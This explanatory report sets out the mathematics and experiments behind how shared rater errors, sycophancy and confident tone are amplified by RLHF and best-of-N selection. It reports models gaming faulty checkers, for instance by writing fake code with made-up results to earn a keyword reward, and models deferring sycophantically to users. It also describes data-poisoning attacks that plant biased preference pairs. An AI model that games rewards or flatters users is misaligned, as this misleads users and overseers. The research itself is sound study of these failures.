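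The same caution applies when a developer measures how often raters agree with its own researchers, as OpenAI did when it screened raters for InstructGPT. Such agreement is evidence of accuracy only on questions where someone has checked that the researchers are right. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where tests independently checked the programs, the students' verdicts matched one another more closely than they matched the test results.

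A developer can measure raters' accuracy by mixing in questions with independently checked answers and recording how often raters approve wrong answers. Measuring each subject separately matters because a rater who reliably catches bad advice about heartburn may still accept a faulty answer in chemistry.

### Errors in the answer key

Those checks are only as accurate as the answer key, and even keys written by experts can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the set, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

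A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported a corrected release that addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The rate was similar for the main set and the research-level problems in Tier 4, at about 43% and 38%. The corrections covered problem statements as well as answers, so 42% is not the rate at which the mathematicians got answers wrong.

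Developers use FrontierMath to test finished models, not to reward them during training, so an error in it distorts a published score but does not push a model towards a wrong answer. Its error rate also doesn't measure how often raters are wrong, because writing an original problem and its solution is a different task from judging somebody else's answer.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) found that scores rose after the faulty answers were corrected, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. We would expect this if the errors had hurt all the models about equally. If the faulty answers had resembled one model's typical mistakes, that model would have received credit for those mistakes and dropped in the ranking after the correction.

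By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was solving 88% of the corrected Tier 4 problems. When a model needs only one attempt to solve a problem that takes a specialist days, a rater with ten minutes and no answer key probably can't check the solution, even with a degree in mathematics. An answer key is more reliable than a specialist's quick judgment, but it also needs careful review.

A faulty answer key also distorts any measurement of the raters' accuracy. Suppose raters mark answers as correct or incorrect and are right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong on 10% of the answers. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the raters will match the key only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and look worse than they are. If instead the raters are wrong on exactly the answers where the key is wrong, they will appear perfect.

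## How a shared error becomes a reward score and then a habit

How often raters prefer a wrong answer doesn't by itself determine how often the trained model gives it. Suppose raters compare the two answers to the disease-test question many times and pick the 95% answer in 60% of the comparisons. The trained model could end up saying 95% in 7% of its replies or in 76%, depending on what it said before training and how hard the developer pushes it towards high scores. These figures come from two formulas, one that turns raters' choices into scores and one that turns scores into behaviour. The inputs, including the 60%, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

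### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a hidden score, r, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that each answer wins half the time. Solving for the gap gives:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

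If the 95% answer beats the 2% answer in 60% of comparisons, its score is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 higher. A win rate of 90% would give a gap of 2.197, and 99% a gap of 4.595. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model until the win rates it predicts match the recorded choices as closely as possible. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the gap settles at 0.405. Ten times as many comparisons from similar raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

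The gap is the same whether six raters in ten firmly believe the 95% figure or all of them are unsure and lean slightly towards it.

### From scores to answers

The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from the base policy. The usual objective is to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base policy's, and is zero if they haven't moved. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers over staying close to the base policy. Many papers instead use β for the strength of the KL penalty, so in those papers a larger β means less pressure.

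For two possible answers, we can find the best trade-off directly. Let p₀ be the share of 95% answers before training, p the share afterwards and d the score gap. The objective becomes:

p × d − (1/β) × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting its slope to zero gives:

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(βd)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the 95% answer by e^(βd). With any number of answers, each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward).

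Suppose the base policy outputs 95% in 30% of its replies, so the odds of that answer are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429. With a reward gap of 0.405, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. At β = 1, the odds rise to 0.643, or 39% of replies. At β = 5, the original odds are multiplied by 1.5⁵ = 7.59 and reach 3.25, or 76% of replies.

| Share of 95% answers before training | After training at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
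|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The trained model can be wrong more often than the raters were. If the model starts with a 50% error rate, training at β = 1 would reproduce the raters' 60% error rate exactly, but more optimization pressure would push it higher.

The second row shows how much a base policy that usually answers correctly protects against the error. If the policy almost never answers 95%, training has few such answers to reinforce. Current models probably answer this well-known puzzle correctly nearly every time, so the first row better describes questions on which the model's answers vary. Raters are often unsure about those questions too.

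### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model to select answers. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If every 95% answer scores above every 2% answer, one 95% answer among the N is enough to win:

P(the chosen answer is 95%) = 1 − (1 − p₀)^N

With N = 4 and a starting share of 30%, this is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. The result depends on the sign of the score gap, not its size.

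| Comparisons won by the 95% answer | Score gap | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 31% | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 39% | 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 2.197 | 79% | almost 100% | 76% |

Every row starts with 30% wrong answers. In the second row, raters are almost evenly split, and training at β = 5 raises the share of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points. Best-of-4 raises it by 46 points because it picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Real answers also vary in clarity and length, so some 2% answers would outscore some 95% answers. The size of the score gap would then affect best-of-4 too, by changing how often a 95% answer ranked first.

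Some developers train the model on the selected answers and repeat the process. If the model learned to reproduce each round's selected answers perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 would have the same effect as one round of best-of-64. A wrong answer that started at 1% would reach 4% after one round, 15% after two and 47% after three. Repeated selection can therefore make an error common even when the base policy is knowledgeable enough to make it rarely at first.

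### When training makes an error more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of these results. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their main theorem gives the change in the share of endorsing answers after ideal training:

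change = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when endorsing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward) than other answers. For each prompt, the covariance and the average of e^(β × reward) are calculated over the base policy's answers, before any training against the reward. Sycophancy grows if and only if the covariance divided by that average is positive when averaged over prompts.

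The theorem holds for any measurable behaviour, so A can also mark whether an answer says 95%. With a starting share of 30% and β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105 and the average is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15. Dividing the covariance by the average gives an increase of 0.091, which takes the share from 30% to 39%, as before. A low starting share limits the increase because it makes the first part of the covariance small: 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.21, but at a 1% share the same product is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01.

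For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues replace the exponential with a power of each answer's rank among the base policy's answers. A larger N therefore gives more weight to the very top of the ranking.

Under weak training pressure, the direction of change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can reverse it. Suppose every 95% answer scores 1, while 90% of the 2% answers score 0 and the other 10% are so clear that they score 5. The 2% answers then average only 0.5. With weak pressure (β = 0.1), the share of 95% answers rises from 30% to 31%, but with strong pressure (β = 1) it falls to 7% because training heavily favors the 2% answers that score 5. Strong training may also increase the share of wrong answers when raters prefer correct ones on average, if they would rate a few wrong answers extremely highly.

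### Why a majority preference is not sufficient

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the raters using mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they calculate the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the endorsing answer. The average over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this statistic equals the endorsing answer's score minus the correcting answer's, averaged over the pairs. A positive value means weak training will make the error more common.

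Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a positive value, because log-odds give great weight to heavy defeats. Suppose nine in ten of the 95% answers are plausible and beat the 2% answers 60% of the time. The tenth also tells the patient to start chemotherapy immediately, and wins only 1% of the time. The 95% answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are:

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

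So 95% answers score lower on average, even though most comparisons favour them. Very gentle training, with β below about 0.1, would make them slightly rarer.

At β = 1 in this example, the chemotherapy advice almost disappears, but the share of 95% answers, the plausible version of the error, rises from 30% to 37%. That rise is larger than the fall in chemotherapy advice. Raters who catch only absurd mistakes can therefore train a model to make believable mistakes more often.

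If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the statistic can even have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.316 but the best-fitting scores favour the correcting answers by 0.066. They also prove that this can't happen if the bias is large enough. How large it must be depends on how badly the reward model misfits raters' choices and on how lopsided those choices are. If every win rate lies between 10% and 90%, an average misfit of 4 percentage points would be enough to void the guarantee for a gap of 0.405.

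### Raters who share the user's mistake

A rater may favour an answer that endorses the user's belief, either out of kindness or because the rater shares the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs have the most effect when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. For example, a user who believes that a positive test means a 95% chance of illness may state this in the prompt and then give a higher rating to an answer that agrees. An independent rater is less likely to hold the misconception than someone who has just expressed it.

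They don't test the conjecture. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal fits the description because users were rating replies to their own messages, but OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, so the signal's effect can't be isolated. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, train a reward model on each group's choices, and compare the results.

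Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took questions from public factual tests and added a user's tentative guess. For example, they followed a question about whether muscle turns into fat without exercise with "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

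On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. The rate was similar for all three models.

This percentage doesn't measure how often raters were wrong. The two sets of instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that tone may have affected the reward models' scores. Reward models this small may also lack the relevant facts, so they could give a higher score to a false answer that their raters would have rejected. At least one prompt was a question about the model's favourite colour, which has no correct answer.

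The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and fell on the others. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. On the full set of prompts, the language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

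### A penalty for the error

If training amplifies an error because it scores too highly, the developer could subtract something from its score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy more common:

corrected reward = reward − λA

For a single prompt, λ = (1/β) × log(A/B), where A is the average of e^(β × reward) among endorsing answers and B is its average among the rest. If λ is negative, no penalty is needed. In the simple disease-test example, λ is 0.405, which cancels the score gap and leaves the share of answers giving 95% at 30%. The penalty prevents the share of endorsing answers from increasing, but doesn't correct mistakes the base policy already made.

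Applying it requires a detector that recognises endorsement of a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for the 95% figure, but the detector would miss an error that the developer shares with the raters. A detector can also be unreliable, and training may then teach the model to endorse the belief too subtly for the detector to detect.

Shapira and colleagues don't test their own penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar agreement signal. It is still unknown whether the smallest possible correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

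### Learning the claim or learning a cue

All these formulas assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt separately, but a real reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater has seen. How far a shared error spreads depends on what the reward model carries over from one prompt to another.

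Suppose the 95% answers were confident and the 2% answers were full of qualifications. A reward model could fit the raters' choices in two ways. It could learn the false claim itself, that one minus the false positive rate gives the chance of illness. Or it could learn a cue, a visible feature such as a confident tone that goes with winning. The developer could tell which by having the reward model score four new answers:

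| New answer | Score if the model learned the claim | Score if the model learned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, 95% | High | High |
| Hesitant, 95% | High | Low |
| Confident, 2% | Low | High |
| Hesitant, 2% | Low | Low |

The original comparisons include only the kinds of answer in the first and last rows, so they can't settle the matter. Collecting ratings of the other two kinds would help settle it.

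A false claim that a model learns from raters does the most damage on similar questions, such as those about other medical tests, and rewriting answers in a more careful tone won't remove it. If the model instead learns to favor a cue such as confidence, the effect can reach questions about tax or engineering, including topics on which the raters never made a mistake. Favoring confidence can also be harmless, or even helpful, where confident answers tend to be correct.

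*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides evidence that reward models pick up superficial cues. It examined features that were more common in either the chosen or the rejected answers in training data. Across those features, the reward model's choice differed from most people's choice in 39.4% of evaluations. So a reward model can exaggerate a slight pattern in the ratings until it favours answers that most raters would reject.

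### Planting a shared bias

The most direct way to check the theory is to put a known bias into preference comparisons and test the model trained on them. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) took pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed each answer with a first name associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then judged the pairs, with four raters per pair. Each rater's judgments depended on both the quality of the answers and a bias towards certain names.

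The biases varied from rater to rater but averaged about 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. At that level, a rater choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one with the favoured kind of name 73% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues trained language models directly on these comparisons with DPO. A model that started out equally likely to give either kind of name ended up giving the favoured kind 96% of the time. In the reweighting formula, a gap of 1.0 would produce the same shift if β were about 3.2.

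The trained model had learned a bias unrelated to the content of the answers. The experiment also shows why the shared part of a bias matters most. A language model has no information about who rated what, so it can represent a liking for a name that raters have in common, but not one rater's liking and another's dislike. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish a shared liking from a real difference in quality using the comparisons alone, which limits any attempt to recover the truth from biased ratings.

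The same pattern appeared in real comparisons from 227 raters who tended to favour longer answers and formatted text. DPO made the model's answers longer. Whether that was a mistake depends on how useful the extra length was.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted comparisons as an attack. They added pairs that favoured positive or negative mentions of a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees, and these pairs made up 1–5% of the data. The reward model was still right on about 72% of ordinary pairs, as it had been without the planted ones. But it preferred answers with the planted content to good ordinary answers in 80–95% of comparisons.

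The researchers then ran three rounds of best-of-32, training the language model on the selected answers each time. In 18 of 24 combinations of subject and attitude, the planted content became more and more common and reached at least 10% of the selected answers. In many of the positive cases, it appeared in almost every answer, even when the question was unrelated to the subject.

The starting share mattered, as the formulas predict. Every attack succeeded where the language model already produced the planted content in more than 5.3% of its answers. If the reward model always scored such content highest, one round of best-of-32 would raise its share from 5.3% to about 82%. The reward model wasn't responsible for the whole effect, because the planted answers were also in the data for the first stage of fine-tuning, which raised the starting share. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the share of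 planted data from 0.01% to 5% and likewise concluded that small amounts can substantially change a model's behaviour.

These experiments show that a small share of the whole dataset can determine what a model learns about a particular subject, though they used older models and an attacker's pairs are more consistent than honest mistakes. Few ordinary comparisons would have involved Coca Cola, so the planted ones probably supplied most of the evidence about it. The same could happen with a rare disease if only a dozen comparisons in a million concern it and most of the raters share a misconception. The other comparisons won't correct the error.

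None of these experiments planted a false technical belief like the 95% figure. They are good evidence that training amplifies a shared preference for a visible feature, but weaker evidence that it amplifies a claim that the base policy's training data gives reason to doubt.

### Swapping labels at random

Random mistakes affect the score gap differently. If a share c of comparisons get the wrong label by accident, a true win rate P becomes:

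P × (1 − c) + (1 − P) × c

Suppose raters correctly prefer the 2% answer 60% of the time. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowers this to 58%, and reversing 30% lowers it to 54%. The reward gap in favour of the right answer shrinks from 0.405 to 0.323 and 0.160 respectively, but it doesn't change sign unless more than half the labels are reversed. A shared mistaken belief can change the sign straight away by moving raters from 60% for the right answer to 60% for the wrong one.

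Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a public dataset, at rates from 0% to 50%, and trained reward models on the results. For DeBERTa, a small model, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the reward margin, which is the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it took 32.6%.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped. With 30% swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random swaps mostly shrink the gap between the two scores without reversing it. A developer who monitored accuracy alone could miss a large loss of signal.

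The formula doesn't fit these results exactly. It implies that swapping 25% of labels should shrink any gap by at least half, so Gemma was less affected than an ideal reward model would be. Real reward models train on limited data and may not reach the optimum.

Wu also compared swaps on easy and hard pairs, classified by a reward model's margins. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of pairs after the hard swaps, compared with 23% after the easy ones. If raters make most of their mistakes on difficult comparisons, experiments that spread errors evenly will underestimate the damage. However, a narrow margin may mean that the two answers were about equally good, not that the question was technically difficult.

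Random errors can also strengthen the link between a cue and the reward score. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet longer answers still tended to score higher. When this reward model selected from 64 answers, a reward model trained on the original labels scored its choices no higher than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores rose steadily as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching them would have seen what looked like improvement.

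### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Researchers can compare random and systematic errors more closely in experiments with automatic checkers, because they know the right answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to 90%. The researchers then introduced various errors into the checker.

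| Error in the checker | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rejects or accepts some answers at random | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

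When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers, the models learned to give correct answers that it would accept. In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and one of the models learned to answer correctly in Chinese. Wrongly accepted answers were more harmful because training did not discourage them. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly correct, it was soon approving almost every answer, so its scores no longer gave the model anything to learn from.

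The two keywords had different effects because the model learned different habits with each. Answers beginning with "Certainly" usually still contained proper arithmetic, but to earn the "python" reward, the model wrote imitation computer code followed by a made-up result. A cue therefore does the most damage when the behaviour that produces it interferes with answering correctly.

The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with versions that accepted them only above it or only below it. The one-sided versions accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse final results, apparently because their errors pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

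Earlier, more optimistic theory assumed that a checker's errors are random. It implied that a model can eventually learn the task perfectly as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The lay readers who approved 95% of accurate medical answers and 87% of inaccurate ones would meet this condition by 8 percentage points. A model trained on their verdicts would slowly learn to answer correctly if their mistakes were random, but if they consistently approved particular kinds of wrong answer, it could learn to produce those instead.

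*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reaches a similar conclusion. Accepting wrong answers in a way the model can exploit stops or reverses its progress, while random errors mostly delay it. But with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the base policy, random errors also lower the final result. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger have limited or gradual effects. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a language model used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks.

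These checkers mark single answers right or wrong, whereas a reward model gives graded scores based on comparisons. The closest parallel is a reward model that has accurately learned which wrong answers raters accept. Training can then lead the language model to find and repeat those answers, as it did with the near misses.

An occasional accurate check can prevent much of this. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker in every tenth training step was enough to restore most of the improvement when the faulty one had only stopped progress, but they needed it in every second step when the faulty one had caused a collapse. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A model can open with "Certainly" and still give the right answer, but it can't do the same with a reply of 95% to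 the disease test, because that reply is itself the wrong answer.

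## What raters take for correctness

A rater who doesn't know the answer to the disease-test question still has to choose between 95% and 2%. The rater may judge by whether a reply sounds confident or whether it agrees with what the user already believed. Researchers have looked for the influence of both cues in raters' judgements, reward models and trained models. The evidence is stronger for raters and reward models than for the effect of training.

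### Assertive answers and missed errors

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited native English speakers through Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, mostly written by language models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained.

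The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so the scorers may have missed the factual errors or noticed them and not minded much.

Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. They had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters rightly marked the swapped answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than answers shown with their own prompts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and then expect a bad one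 to contain mistakes.

A second experiment, with 1,500 answers, tested whether tone has a similar effect. The researchers gave the language models instructions that the raters didn't see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to reply cautiously, defensively and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more were to use complex or simple language. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

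An instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes. The three authors therefore checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and used their own verdicts as gold labels. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out replies in which the model refused to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Raters reported a factual error | Authors found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
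| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the authors found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers. Even if every error that raters reported was real, they caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and 57% of those in cautious answers. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters reported about as many errors in answers written in complex language as in those written in simple language.

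The raters had instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the gold labels, which they assigned themselves, are not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 checks evenly over the five conditions, each percentage in the right-hand column comes from 60 answers at most, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight answers. That difference could be partly chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain that way.

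Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, and complexity did at 0.53. Neither correlation shows which way the influence runs, because good answers may simply sound more assertive.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is preliminary. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same quality score, Llama sounded more assertive. But the models also differed in size and training data, and the researchers recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

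### Liking certainty or disliking doubt

Raters could prefer assertive answers because they like certainty or because they dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found more evidence that they dislike doubt. The researchers distinguished plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") from emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). They then searched four datasets of preference comparisons, one labelled synthetic, for emphatic and hedging phrases.

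Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the answers that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

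Hosking and colleagues found that raters trust assertive answers. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result, but Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, whereas Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the whole answer. For example, the reply "A positive result means a 95% chance of illness" to the disease-test question sounds authoritative, but Zhou and colleagues would class it as plain because it contains no emphatic phrase.

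In all the studies, answers that express doubt are rated lowest. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored only slightly higher than answers written without any instruction. The studies differ on whether extra certainty slightly raises or lowers ratings. Where it lowers them, the reason may be that "I'm 100% certain" sounds odd in an otherwise authoritative answer.

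Neither study changed the wording while keeping the content the same. The hidden instruction to be cautious also told the model to act as if it didn't know the topic, and chosen and rejected answers in preference data differ in many ways. A better test would show raters the same answer in plain, emphatic and hedged versions.

If raters mainly dislike doubt, training will tend to delete phrases such as "I'm not sure" rather than add claims of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on it about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. People therefore trust a model that stops hedging nearly as much as one that claims to be certain.

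### The same preference in reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the four datasets. They gave it a question about a country's capital and only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. The raters' preference was far weaker. If "9% less often" means plain answers won by about 55 to 45, the gap would be only about 0.2. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because the openings named no capital city and so gave the reward model little but the wording to score. The model had also probably seen few such fragments in training. The result still fits the evidence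 from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models can exaggerate a slight pattern in the ratings.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence level from 0 to 10. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one had a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a random number from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the answer with the higher number.

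Preferring high confidence can be reasonable when the answer is good, but the reward models also preferred it on answers that RewardBench classes as worse. When Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

The researchers also compared language models before and after preference training, on multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. Before training, the models' stated confidence varied widely. After training, it clustered near the top of the scale, whether developers had used DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version trained with RLHF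 did the opposite.

Training that raises a model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily make that confidence less accurate, because it can also improve the answers. Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they write that PPO made calibration worse, meaning that stated confidence matched actual accuracy less closely. For a Llama 3 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in 9 of 12 comparisons, in some cases because the model got more answers right. For a Mistral model that answered without written reasoning, the gap grew slightly on five of six question sets.

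Leng and colleagues propose retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On the everyday-knowledge questions, this reduced the Llama model's gap from about 17 percentage points to 12. The method needs no new gold labels because it treats the raters' choice as a sign of quality, so it can reinforce a mistake that raters share. If most of them picked the 95% answer to the disease-test question, the retrained reward model would learn to prefer a more confident version of that answer.

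All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and the OpenAssistant reward model was small even then. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well later reward models detect factual errors, although it doesn't vary the tone. It includes 475 factual prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models told to include subtle mistakes. The leading reward models and judge models picked the accurate answer on 67% to 87% of prompts, while guessing would give 25%.

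Even the best reward model tested gave its highest score to an inaccurate answer on about one prompt in eight. On those prompts, best-of-4 selection would have returned a wrong answer even though a right one was available. Malik and colleagues labeled the answers with two language models and kept only the labels on which both agreed, so a misconception shared by both models could have remained in the answer key.

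### Agreeing with the user

If a user writes "I tested positive, so I'm 95% likely to be ill, right?", the 95% answer has two advantages, because it sounds plausible and agrees with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favor such agreement. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more assertive and closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

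A single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, although the strongest one depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with the preference for matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

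Sharma and colleagues tested whether people and reward models prefer truth to agreement by pairing convincing answers that confirmed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it. Both tended to prefer the truthful answers, but sometimes chose the ones that confirmed the misconception.

They also used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, to train a model and to select answers. Stronger optimisation made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others rarer. For comparison, they had the same reward model score each answer after a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-N selection with these scores produced more truthful answers than selection with the ordinary ones. The reward model could therefore distinguish true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested, perhaps because agreement with the user also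 raised those scores.

The five assistants in the study often deferred to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them several times.

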